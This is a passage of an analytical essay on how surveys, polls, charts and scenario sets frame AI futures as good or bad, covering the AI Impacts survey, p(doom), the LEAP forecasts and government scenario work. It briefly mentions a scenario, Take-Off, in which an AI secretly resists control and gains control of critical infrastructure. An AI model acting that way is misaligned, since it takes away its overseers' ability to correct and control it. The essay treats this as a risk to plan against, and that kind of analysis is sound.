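The policies Anthropic supports are a better test of its motives. It supports the California and New York laws on advanced AI, which exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue and so put the burden on Anthropic and its largest rivals. That would be odd if it wanted regulation to keep small competitors out. Amodei's support for chip export controls is weaker evidence, because he would have reason to support them whether his motive was public or commercial. He defends them as a way to stop an authoritarian government from dominating the world, but they also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

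A motive that could explain both cheerful and alarming essays can help us examine what they take for granted, but it can't show which of them is accurate. Both of Amodei's essays and Altman's assume that leading companies will keep building more powerful AI, and their businesses depend on the same assumption. The main exception is Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, in which the company would have to tell the world to stop building its most valuable product. According to Mills, some employees at leading AI companies already consider certain models too powerful ever to release, so Anthropic may have to decide whether to follow that plan.

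## Surveys and charts that score the future as good or bad

The company leaders' essays are long enough to explain who controls AI and who gains from it. Most other people's expectations reach the public as survey results, and respondents can choose only from the answers offered. If those answers only range from good to bad, the results cannot show what kind of future each person had in mind.

### How AI researchers divided their probabilities

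In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. It contacted people who had recently published in six leading AI journals and conferences, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, took part (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

The main question about the long run concerned "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that it would exist one day and say how positive or negative they expected "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run". They answered by dividing 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as an example of extremely bad.

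A person can consistently give some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, as 64% of respondents in the survey did. Someone who expects AI to become very powerful has reason to think that it could end many diseases and that people could lose control of it. People who expect little from AI will put most of their probability on outcomes in the middle.

Grace and colleagues call respondents "net optimists" if they thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 68.3% did. Yet 48.4% of these optimists, about a third of all respondents, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Overall, 57.8% of respondents gave it at least that chance, so most of those who did were net optimists. Among net pessimists, 58.6% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. Grace and colleagues conclude that an "optimism vs pessimism" axis cannot represent such views.

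Researchers' optimism is also a poor guide to which policies they want. When AI Impacts asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 38% chose faster progress, 35% slower and 27% the current speed.

The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%, but these figures depend on the wording. Most respondents also answered one of three more direct questions about extinction. The median estimate was 5% for the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 10% for the chance that an inability to control AI would cause the same result. The second can't be more likely than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause that result. Different respondents answered each question, and mentioning a cause seems to have raised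 the estimates. The 2022 survey had the same pattern.

Researchers' views may have changed since the 2023 survey, whose answers predate AI that can complete a week's worth of software work. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), still treated it as the most recent large survey of experts. The report cites a journal version from October 2025, but that version uses the same answers.

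### What a single "p(doom)" leaves out

In discussions of AI risk, people often reduce their views to a "p(doom)", their probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, usually human extinction. These numbers are easy to compare, and a high one is a reason to take the danger seriously, but a government can't work out what to do from the number alone.

Suppose that Noor and Tom both have a p(doom) of 10%. Noor mainly fears that AI will escape human control, while Tom mainly fears that terrorists will use AI to make a biological weapon. A government is considering two policies, and Noor and Tom agree about what each would do:

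- A pause in training more powerful models would cut the risk of losing control by two thirds. It would not affect terrorism, because existing models are already good enough for that.
- A ban on models that anyone can download would cut the risk from terrorism by two thirds. It would raise the risk of losing control by a third, because fewer outsiders could search the models for faults.

| | Noor | Tom |
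| - | - | - |
| Risk from losing control | 9% | 1% |
| Risk from terrorism | 1% | 9% |
| p(doom) | 10% | 10% |
| p(doom) after the pause | 4% | 9.3% |
| p(doom) after the ban | 12.3% | 4.3% |

Noor should support the pause and oppose the ban. Tom should support the ban and would gain little from the pause. The figures are invented, but the conflict doesn't depend on the exact values.

A person's p(doom) also doesn't show how likely they think it is that someone will build the dangerous system. If Noor thought there was a 10% chance of superintelligence and that it would certainly kill everyone, her p(doom) would be 10%, and she would want to stop anyone from building it. Tom's p(doom) would also be 10% if he was sure that someone would build it and gave it a 10% chance of killing everyone, but he would have more reason to invest in making it safe. AI Impacts avoided this ambiguity by telling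 respondents to assume that the technology would exist.

A p(doom) of 10% doesn't show what someone expects in the other 90% of cases. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases if it doesn't kill everyone may accept more risk than someone who expects only slightly better office software.

Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about forecasts in general. Knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening does not show officials whether a particular decision would change that chance. The researchers recommend asking how a forecast would change under different policies. Even then, officials who accept the same forecasts may choose differently because their aims, budgets and tolerance for risk differ.

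### Feelings, pace and control in opinion polls

Many polls measure how the public feels about AI. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, regularly asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports that, of 3,488 American adults surveyed in June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally. The share who were more concerned was 50% in June 2025 and 37% in 2021, when the question was worded slightly differently.

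Other polls ask people to judge AI's effects, and then ask about its pace, its regulation or who will benefit. Four American polls from 2026 can be compared. One is from Pew (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*) and one is from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026). YouGov ran the other two for The Economist and reported them in *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) and *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026). The Economist/YouGov (2026) results for early May and the end of May also give the sample sizes.

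| Poll | Sample | Feeling or verdict | Pace, regulation or benefits |
| - | - | - | - |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February | 5,119 | Effect on society over 20 years: 40% negative, 16% positive, 31% equally both | 63% think AI is advancing too quickly, 2% too slowly |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 1,330 | Effect on the US over ten years: 42% negative, 17% positive | 65% think the government has done too little to regulate AI |
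| YouGov, 9–11 May | 1,549 | Long-term effect on society: 51% pessimistic, 25% optimistic | 71% think development is too fast, and 64% think economic gains for everyone are unlikely |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 1,604 | Effect on the economy: 41% mostly or entirely negative, 17% mostly or entirely positive | 65% think AI is advancing too quickly, 1% too slowly |

In all four polls, more people want slower progress or more regulation than judge AI negatively. In the Pew poll, at least 23% of adults must have thought that AI was advancing too quickly without predicting a negative effect on society. They may expect benefits that would be just as good later.

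Experts and the public can feel differently about AI but want similar policies. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Among the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% of the public. But 57% of the experts and 55% of the public wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, and more than half of each group worried more about too little regulation than about too much.

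Political parties can also differ on one question and agree on another. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. Overall, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, but the share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. Similar shares of both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control, protect workers and promote innovation. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults considered human control highly important, and about half said the same of innovation. At least three in ten must therefore have considered both highly important, although people often present the two as opposing causes in public debate.

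People's feelings about AI are still related to what they expect from it. In YouGov's early May poll, 55% of those who thought AI was likely to bring economic gains for everyone were optimistic about its long-term effects, while 69% of those who thought this unlikely were pessimistic. But among people who were not at all worried about AI replacing the jobs they and their families rely on, 35% were pessimistic, so they must have had other reasons.

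Young adults can appear hopeful or fearful about AI in sound polls, depending on the question. In the same poll, people under 30 were the most optimistic age group, at 33%, and the most likely to expect gains for everyone. They were also more worried than older people about losing jobs they rely on. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited rose from 47% to 55% in a year.

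Answers also depend on whom the question is about. YouGov's later poll found that 37% expected AI to affect them personally for the better and 35% for the worse, a far more even split than for the economy. Pessimism also doesn't usually mean expecting extinction. Only 22% agreed that if anybody builds superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die.

Polls can also let people express mixed feelings. The polling company Ipsos reports excitement and nervousness separately. In its *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, an average of 52% of people across 30 countries in 2025 said that products and services using AI made them excited, and 53% said AI made them nervous. These add up to 105%, so at least 5% must have felt both, and the true share could be much higher. In *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, Ipsos again found almost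 equal numbers and noted that in many cases the same people felt both.

Most American voters want AI to be developed carefully, but they disagree about who should oversee it. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid development. When asked who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

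### The Dallas Fed's chart of living standards

Charts can impose the same division. In June 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, one of the regional banks in America's central banking system, published an article with a chart of American economic output per person. The article (Wynne and Derr, in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*) traces output from 1870 to 2024, during which it grew by about 1.9% a year, and continues it to 2050 along four lines:

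- Growth continues at its historical rate.
- AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for ten years.
- In a benign "singularity", machines surpass human intelligence and learn to produce everything, so scarcity ends and the line shoots upwards.
- In a less benign singularity, the machines become malevolent and people die out, so the line falls to zero.

Wynne and Derr called both singularity lines hypothetical and wrote that there was "little empirical evidence" for giving them much weight. They considered the extra 0.3 points more reasonable, and estimated that it would raise output per person in 2050 by only a few thousand dollars. They argued that AI would probably improve living standards at a familiar pace, as electricity and computers had.

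The chart's extreme scenarios attracted more attention than its modest forecast. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* put human extinction and infinite wealth in its headline alongside that forecast. In *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, Richey objects that no model or calculation supports the two extreme lines. The objection is fair because the lines look like projections when placed beside 150 years of data, even though the text explains that they are not.

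Another weakness is the large gap between the modest line and the extremes. The 0.3 points is the lowest of a range of estimates by Goldman Sachs economists, whose median was 1.5 points and whose highest was 3. Over ten years, 0.3 extra points would make output per person about 3% higher than it would otherwise have been, compared with about 16% for the median estimate and about a third for the highest. Wynne and Derr mention these larger estimates in the text but do not draw them, although the estimates are more relevant to a finance ministry than a scenario of infinite wealth.

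Output per person doesn't show who gains. If a few people owned all the machines in the benign singularity, average output would still rise steeply. After extinction, output per person would be undefined rather than zero, because there would be no people to divide by.

### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a white paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, introduced a different kind of survey. The panel, known as LEAP, often asks AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting events) to forecast a measurable result under different speeds of AI progress.

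LEAP has three scenarios for 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant. With rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. Moderate progress lies in between. In November 2025, *Introducing LEAP* gave the average expert's figures as 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. Experts were asked what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match, so these figures are not strictly probabilities. The Institute corrected its white paper after a reader pointed this out.

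Two 2026 surveys from the Forecasting Research Institute used the slow and rapid scenarios. The first, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covers harms, and the second, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covers benefits.

| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
| - | - | - |
| Chance by 2100 of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2% | 10% |
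| Losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| American life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

Experts therefore expect rapid progress to bring both more danger and longer lives. If asked only whether AI will go well, they would have to combine these expectations into one answer. They also gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if progress is rapid. Yet they expected average life satisfaction, about 5.4 out of 10 worldwide, to change little however fast AI progresses.

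The forecasts do not show what would happen if a government slowed AI down. Progress could be slow because the technology reached a limit, investors lost interest or countries agreed on strict rules, and the risks might differ in each case. LEAP's scenarios also vary the speed of progress without specifying who controls AI.

LEAP has asked how large AI's impact will be separately from whether it will be good or bad. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a scale by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards rank as a technology of the decade, electricity as one of the century and agriculture as one of the millennium. A high rank can reflect harm as well as benefit. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching the level of electricity by 2040 and a 24% chance of reaching that of agriculture.

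The same survey asked whether AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive. Among experts, 57.5% said yes, close to the 56% in McClain and colleagues' survey. Among the public, 42% said yes, compared with 17% in the earlier survey. This difference is more likely to come from forecasting panel members being unlike the general public, or from the two surveys offering different answer choices, than from an improvement in public opinion, which other polls suggest has worsened.

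The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American foreign policy institute, built its survey around the concentration of power. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* examines how the world order in 2035 would depend on whether few or many actors can produce the most advanced AI, and on who governs it. CFR (2026) reports that the 350 experts were particularly worried about AI companies gaining power over the governments that should oversee them. A scale from good to bad would not distinguish that worry from a fear of terrorism or unemployment.

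### Mapping people by outcome and by degree of change

Doom or Bloom, a 2026 website, maps more than 40 public figures on two axes, and visitors can answer questions to find their own position. The first axis, from doom to bloom, scores the future as good or bad. The website adds a second axis for the degree of civilisational change, which describes the future without judging it, because people can hope for a transformed world or for a familiar one.

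The second axis separates people the first would group together. The site appears to list its public figures in order from doom to bloom. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the team behind AI 2027, is next to Ed Zitron, a writer who thinks the industry greatly exaggerates what its products can do. Both expect AI to turn out badly, but Kokotajlo fears machines that surpass people and Zitron fears an expensive failure. Further towards bloom, Arvind Narayanan, who considers AI a normal technology, is close to Sam Altman, who is trying to build superintelligence.

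But the map would place Noor and Tom together, because both expect AI to change the world and give the same odds of disaster. Neither axis shows whether they fear the machines or the people who use them.

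## Where good and bad enter the scenario sets, and why

Survey respondents have little time for each question and must choose from a fixed list, while scenario writers usually have much longer and choose their own axes. The table below compares both kinds of work and applies the two-step test to each axis. It omits ordinary opinion polls and the essays by Amodei and Altman, which don't set out separate scenarios.

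| Work | What varies | Kind of axis | How the makers chose the scenarios |
| - | - | - | - |
| *Five Worlds of AI* | Whether AI fizzles; whether civilisation recognisably continues; how life turns out | Two structural, one valence-coded | Picked extreme cases |
| Costa and Aparicio | Education; renewable energy; financial markets | Three mixed | Wrote four storylines, one with good results throughout |
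| GO-Science, 2023 | Capability; access; safety; use; global cooperation | Two structural, three mixed | Cut 32 combinations to 13, then let experts vote; left out favourable worlds |
| GO-Science, 2026 | Capability; distribution; security; adoption; labour displacement; global cooperation | Three structural, two mixed, one disputed | Rewrote the earlier scenarios and added one for balance |
| OECD | Speed of progress in capability | Structural | Described four speeds and eight variants |
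| World Economic Forum | Speed of progress; readiness of the workforce | One structural, one mixed | Filled every cell of the grid |
| Özcan and colleagues | Speed of progress; number of leading developers | Two structural | Filtered 512 combinations, then wrote two endings for each scenario |
| RAND | Number of developers; which country gains | One structural, one mixed | Filled every cell of the grid |
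| AI 2027 | Whether the most capable AI does as its developers intend | Mixed | Wrote the likeliest ending first and a hopeful one second |
| AI 2040: Plan A | Nothing within the work | None | Recommended one future |
| AI Pathways | What kind of AI people build; who builds it | Two structural | Chose two hopeful futures |
| Anthropic, 2023 | How hard it is to make AI safe | Mixed | Divided one scale into three |
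| OpenAI, 2023 | Date of AGI; speed of takeoff | Two structural | Named one of four quadrants as the safest |
| AI Impacts survey | Long-run effect on humanity | Valence-coded | Offered outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad |
| LEAP surveys | Speed of progress | Structural | Described three speeds |
| CFR survey | How many actors can produce the most advanced AI; who governs it | Two structural | Asked how the balance of power depends on each |
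| Dallas Fed chart | Growth in output per person; whether superhuman machines are benign | One mixed, one valence-coded | Drew two ordinary projections and two extremes |
| Doom or Bloom | How good the future is; how much civilisation changes | One valence-coded, one structural | Placed people on a map instead of writing scenarios |

The first thirteen works, down to OpenAI's, are scenario or strategy documents. Of their 30 axes, sixteen are structural, twelve are mixed, one is disputed and only one is valence-coded. That one is the final division in *Five Worlds of AI*, between better and worse lives. These documents therefore don't mostly sort AI futures by how good or bad they are. The last five works do so more often, since three of their eight axes are valence-coded.

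These counts depend partly on judgement. A stricter reader would count the Forum's "readiness" axis and GO-Science's 2023 use axis as valence-coded, because their wording favours one end, and this would raise the total for the documents from one to three. The table also covers prominent works, not a random sample, so it can't show what share of all writing about AI is structural.

### How judgements get in

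The last column of the table leaves more room for judgement than the axes do. RAND and the Forum described every cell of their grids, but most of the others had to choose which scenarios to describe. The Centre for Future Generations calls its process a pragmatic mix of structured methods, expert judgement and practical constraints, and does not present it as a replicable method.

GO-Science lists "balanced" among the principles behind its 2026 scenarios, meaning that they explore both risks and opportunities. To balance a set in this way, its makers must first decide which scenarios are favourable, and a trade union and a software company might disagree about that. Balance can also be measured without judging which scenarios are good, by checking whether the scores on each axis lean towards one end. In the 2023 set, the average scores ranged from 1.8 for cooperation to 3.6 for capability,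 where the midpoint is 3. In the 2026 set they range from 2.4 to 3.4, so the newer set is also more balanced by this measure.

Wording can add a judgement to a neutral axis, sometimes by accident. GO-Science's chart descriptions present high scores as successes. They describe Transformation Economy as "led by Adoption, Security and Displacement", which makes displacement sound like a success even though it means unemployment at recession levels in this scenario.

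A scenario's name can also conflict with its content. *Three AI Futures*, an opinion piece in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, opens with Dickens's line about the best and worst of times and then discusses three futures called the Merger, the Utopia and Agentic AI. The Utopia comes from a book by S. M. Sohn that describes four levels of automation. AI first assists people in business roles, then acts as an independent agent, then runs companies, and finally runs governments. Sohn expects abundance and no poverty, but *Three AI Futures* presents the same sequence as a plausible path to "human subjugation by uncaring machines". Sohn's levels make a usable structural axis, and the two sides could argue about each level in turn, but calling the scenario "Utopia" presupposes Sohn's view of the outcome.

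Paired endings, like those of Özcan and colleagues and of AI 2027, can introduce a judgement of good or bad after a neutral beginning. Journalists and other readers can also add one when they retell a set of scenarios. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) introduces GO-Science's new scenarios as a range. At one end, AI progress slows and causes less disruption than expected. At the other, it takes off, bringing economic growth but also mass job losses and "severe risks". This reduces six axes to one, running from mild to dangerous. Open Frontier doesn't fit on it, because AI progress slows in that scenario but still causes serious disruption. The article later describes all five scenarios fairly, but it also describes each axis as running from the least to the most unpredictable outcome. GO-Science's axes run between two different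 outcomes, neither of which has to be more predictable.

### Liking a technology and judging its risks

One explanation for why people so easily judge AI futures as good or bad draws on research from the 1950s by the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues. They asked people to rate words on scales such as good–bad, strong–weak and active–passive. Evaluation, the good–bad dimension, explained more of the differences between ratings than any other. If people think about AI in the same way, whether a future is good or bad may be the first thing that comes to mind.

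That verdict may then influence what people believe about the facts. In 1994, Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that people who liked an activity tended to rate its benefits as high and its risks as low, while people who disliked it did the reverse. In reality, risks and benefits probably tend to rise together, because societies ban many things that are both dangerous and useless. But the 1994 result might also have occurred because people carefully worked out the net value of each activity and then reported it on both scales.

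Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, used a time limit to test the two explanations. They asked 54 psychology students in Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and air travel. 28 of the students had about five seconds for each rating, and the rest had no time limit. Careful calculation takes time, so hurrying should weaken the pattern if calculation caused it, and strengthen it if feelings did.

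The negative correlation between risk and benefit ratings was stronger with the time limit for 19 of the 23 items. Calculated across students and averaged over all the items, it was −0.37 with the limit and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 with the limit and 0.07 without it, so only the hurried students clearly rated drinks as less beneficial when they saw them as riskier. The evidence is weaker when the correlation is calculated for each student separately. The average was then −0.45 with the limit and −0.33 without it, a difference that only approached statistical significance.

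In a second experiment, Finucane and colleagues gave people information meant to make a technology, such as nuclear power, seem more or less attractive. The information changed how people rated both its risks and its benefits. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment in two larger studies and again found a strong negative relationship between the two ratings. But telling people that a technology had few benefits did not make them think it riskier.

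*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,100 people in Germany about 71 short statements on what AI might do in the next ten years. Each person rated 15 of them for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. Statements rated as riskier tended to be rated as less beneficial, with a correlation of −0.52 between average risk and average benefit. Risk and benefit together explained about 96% of the differences in overall value between statements.

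This doesn't prove that feelings came first. The statements describe very different things, and some, such as "AI is misused by criminals", really are both risky and useless to most people. There were also exceptions, such as AI making valuable art, which participants thought was fairly safe but useless. A correlation of −0.52 means that differences in perceived risk account for only about 27% of the differences in perceived benefit, so many opinions could still be mixed.

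As a group, participants did not simply expect what they hoped for or what they feared. Their likelihood ratings had almost no correlation with overall value (0.05). They strongly expected both self-driving cars and criminal misuse, and expected AI to improve people's relationships least of all.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports that both AI experts and the public thought riskier uses of AI were less beneficial. Perceived risk influenced the experts' overall opinion less than the public's, perhaps because the experts were more familiar with the technology.

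If feelings also shape scenario sets, verdicts should be most common in formats that people answer or read quickly. The table fits this prediction. The preferred ends of different axes should also appear together, because a writer who likes a world will tend to give it every advantage. In GO-Science's sets, safety (later security) and cooperation are the clearest test, because nearly everyone prefers the high end of both. The correlation between their scores is 0.22 in the 2023 set and 0.69 in the 2026 set. Without Augmented Growth, the scenario added for balance, the 2026 figure falls to 0.41. But five scenarios are very few, and the pattern may also reflect good reasoning, since cooperation could make AI safer in reality.

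Other evidence goes against the prediction. LEAP's experts expected rapid progress to bring both a higher chance of catastrophe and longer lives than slow progress would. They seem to have been able to judge risk and benefit separately because they answered separate questions about measurable outcomes. Many scenario writers also include both. In Take-Off, for example, decades' worth of scientific breakthroughs happen within years while AI secretly resists control. The psychological explanation therefore accounts for people's tendency towards a single verdict, but structured methods can largely overcome that tendency.

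### Stories, identities and manifestos

A second explanation is that people may have learned from their culture to imagine AI in pairs of hopes and fears. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal looked at about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction about intelligent machines and grouped their themes into four hopes, each with a matching fear. AI could extend people's lives or take away their humanity, and free them from work or make them obsolete. It could also satisfy their desires or isolate them from one another, and give them power over others or rise up against them.

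In each pair, the same ability can lead to the hope or the fear, as in Futurama and AI-Dystopia. A machine that does all the work brings ease if its owner shares the income, and poverty if not. Brauner and colleagues summarise a British survey by Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan that used these eight themes. Respondents thought the benefits outweighed the concerns in only two of the eight, and felt they had little power over a technology that governments and companies were driving.

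If culture matters, scenario sets from different parts of the world should differ. Brauner and colleagues cite a survey of more than 10,000 people in eight countries, in which worry was common in Australia, Canada and the United States, while people in Brazil, India and Nigeria were more excited. They also cite a comparison of newspaper coverage of the match in which the computer program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Chinese papers portrayed AlphaGo as unthreatening more often than American papers did. But nearly all the works in the table come from Europe or the United States, so comparing them can't test this explanation, and a set that officials in Lagos or Delhi wrote for themselves would be a better test.

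People may also choose beliefs about AI that suit their idea of themselves. In *Thinking about the future of AI shouldn’t feel like choosing options* (2026), the blogger Andy Masley admits that he is "very strongly motivated by the type of guy I'd be" if he held a given belief. He is cheerful, likes markets and thinks technology has greatly improved life, so he is drawn to a future in which AI makes the world strange and new without endangering anyone's survival. He thinks this is a bad way to form a belief, because the same impulse would have made him play down the danger of both world wars.

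Erik Davis (2026), in the newsletter *Burning Shore*, describes something similar in public debate. He writes that reactions to Amodei's most recent essay soon settled into a few standard positions: alarm, excitement, cynicism, hope for regulation, and resignation. Commentators earned attention by taking one of them, and other people coped with their anxiety the same way.

These are two writers' impressions, and they don't show how common the habit is. But they suggest that verdicts should be strongest when people speak for themselves in public, and weaker when a project has to satisfy people with different views. RAND's scenarios are consistent with this, since the team dropped its good-or-bad axis after interviewing experts. Identity doesn't always determine what people predict, though. Masley also recalls warning his students in early 2020, when he was a teacher, that their school would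 soon close because of COVID. He disliked being a prophet of doom, but the trend was too clear to ignore.

The fourth explanation is political. People who want to change policy need a future to promise or to warn about. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three manifestos:

| Manifesto | Future without its remedy | Remedy | Who should decide |
| - | - | - | - |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *The Problem* | Superintelligent AI wipes out humanity | A global "off switch" for development | Governments acting together |
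| Marc Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* | Stagnation | More technology and free markets | Entrepreneurs and investors |
| Distributed AI Research Institute, *Research Philosophy* | AI deepens existing inequality | Research that communities help to lead, and a right to refuse harmful systems | The people whom AI affects, especially marginalised groups |

The first two could stand for pessimism and optimism, though even Andreessen, a venture capitalist, fears a bad future if governments regulate too much. The third doesn't fit on a scale from bad to good because it is mainly about the structural questions of who controls technology and whom it serves. Even openly political writing therefore falls into at least three camps.

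Oldenburg and Papyshev go too far when they call all three manifestos deterministic on the grounds that each presents the future as nearly fixed unless people adopt its remedy. "AI will deepen inequality unless communities gain control over it" is a conditional statement, and its author plainly thinks people can change the outcome. The study's more useful finding is that each manifesto offers only one remedy, whereas scenario planners test several policies in several possible futures. Oldenburg and Papyshev examine only one text from each camp and don't try to explain how such ideas reach policymakers.

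If the political explanation is right, verdicts should be strongest in works that recommend something, and the table roughly fits this. Plan A and AI Pathways start from futures their writers want, while the OECD, which advises many governments with different aims, has the most neutral axis. The political explanation also covers the commercial motives that critics see in the companies' essays, since a company can promote a product or a regulation as a party promotes a programme. The psychological and political explanations, that people give verdicts when they have little time or when they want to persuade, together account for most of the table. The cultural and social explanations are plausible, but the table offers little evidence for or against them.

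### When planners need a verdict

Planners still have good reasons to judge futures as good or bad. One is that nobody can choose a policy without preferring some results to others, so a neutral description of eight worlds gives a minister no reason to act.

But a minister needs to judge what a policy does in each scenario, and that judgement can differ from a judgement of the scenario itself. Suppose a government can retrain a group of office workers for £50 million. If AI spreads slowly, the workers will keep their jobs anyway. If it spreads quickly, job losses will cost £200 million without retraining and £50 million with it.

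| Total cost | AI spreads slowly | AI spreads quickly |
| - | - | - |
| No retraining | £0 | £200 million |
| Retraining | £50 million | £100 million |

In this example, which uses invented figures, retraining saves £100 million if AI spreads fast and wastes £50 million if it spreads slowly, so it is worthwhile if the chance of fast diffusion is above one in three. An official might label fast diffusion the bad world because it costs more whatever the government does, but that label doesn't settle whether to retrain anyone. The official needs to know how fast AI spreads in each scenario before putting a value on the results.

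Planning for catastrophe is a stronger reason to judge scenarios as good or bad. People can't learn from extinction, so someone has to imagine the worst cases in advance, even unlikely ones. A scenario set without them could make a fragile policy look safe.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) criticise how researchers do this. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. The papers rarely discussed infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Risk analysts usually multiply the size of a loss by its probability, but for existential risk from AI both are highly uncertain, and an enormous loss can make almost any probability seem urgent. Bareis and colleagues want researchers to pay less attention to the greatest possible harm and more to the conditions that would have to exist before it could happen.

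The review's search for papers dates from September 2024, so it covers little of the more autonomous AI of 2026. GO-Science now counts AI systems operating outside human control among the dangers that could cause significant harm even without dramatic improvements in capability. That weakens the case for treating loss of control as mere speculation, and it makes the advice about conditions more useful. In Take-Off, for example, an arms race leads people to dismiss warnings, nobody can verify the system's reasoning, and the system gains control of critical infrastructure. A government can look for each of these conditions and try to prevent it, which it couldn't do if the scenario described only AI destroying humanity.

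GO-Science also has a way to plan for surprises without assuming that they are bad. It recommends testing policies against three kinds of shock: a policy that officials expect to work fails, a trend they expect to continue stops, or an event they don't expect happens. Its example of an unexpected event is a welcome one, universal support for industry safety standards. A plan that assumed constant conflict over standards might be badly prepared for that.

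The other argument for verdicts is that people act on hopes and fears. A table of scores is unlikely to persuade anyone to fund safety research or reform a health service. Brauner and colleagues found that perceived benefits influenced how people valued the statements about AI more than perceived risks did, which suggests that hope deserves at least as much attention as fear. A set that contains only dangers can be useful as a stress test, but it may leave out much of what moves people to support a policy.

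### Choosing the future first

In backcasting, planners choose a desired future and work backwards to find out how to reach it. The verdict therefore has to come first. GO-Science recommends the method because people tend to plan from present conditions and favour immediate gains. It describes three tasks:

1. Describe the preferred future, either as a single vision or as a list of outcomes to aim for whichever scenario occurs.
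2. Work back from 2030 to the present, identifying the actions and policies that would have to come before it.
3. Separate what Britain controls from what it can only influence, and find the measures that would help in several futures.

The result is a shared vision and a plan for reaching it. Global Government Forum's account simplifies the first task to choosing one of the scenarios. This matters because every scenario in both of GO-Science's sets has serious problems, and a department might want to combine the secure systems of Augmented Growth with the cheap, widely available models of Open Frontier.

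Even here, the department has to describe the future it wants as well as call it good. It can't work backwards from "AI goes well", because nobody knows what would have to happen the year before. It can work backwards from a specific aim, such as every hospital using AI to read scans by 2030 while a doctor still decides on treatment. The year before, hospitals would need to have trained their staff. Before that, a regulator would have to approve the systems, and earlier still someone would have to run trials and pay for them. Another department might dislike the aim but could still check whether the plan would achieve it.

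Readers of exploratory scenarios can wait to judge whether they are good or bad. In GO-Science's guide for readers of the 2026 set, officials ask how they would meet their objectives in each scenario, plan how to recognise that it is coming, and test their policies against it before they judge it. The final step is to identify good and bad aspects of each scenario, which is especially sensible because it lets an official approve of cheap AI and object to cybercrime in the same one.

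An experiment could test whether this order changes anyone's conclusions. Researchers could give two groups the same scenario, one under the name "Open Frontier" and the other under the older name "Wild West", and ask both to estimate the economic benefits and the amount of crime. If Finucane and colleagues are right, the less attractive name should lower estimates of the benefits and raise estimates of crime, especially among people in a hurry.

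## Combinations that the scenario sets leave out

Each scenario set has its own axes, so finding out what they all leave out requires a common grid. Four questions cover most of the conditions that the sets vary:

- **Capability:** Does AI match most people at most mental work by the mid-2030s (fast) or not (slow)?
- **Diffusion:** Does much of the economy or government depend on AI by the end of the story (fast) or not (slow)?
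- **Control:** Do about five or fewer companies or governments control the most capable AI (concentrated), or do more (dispersed)?
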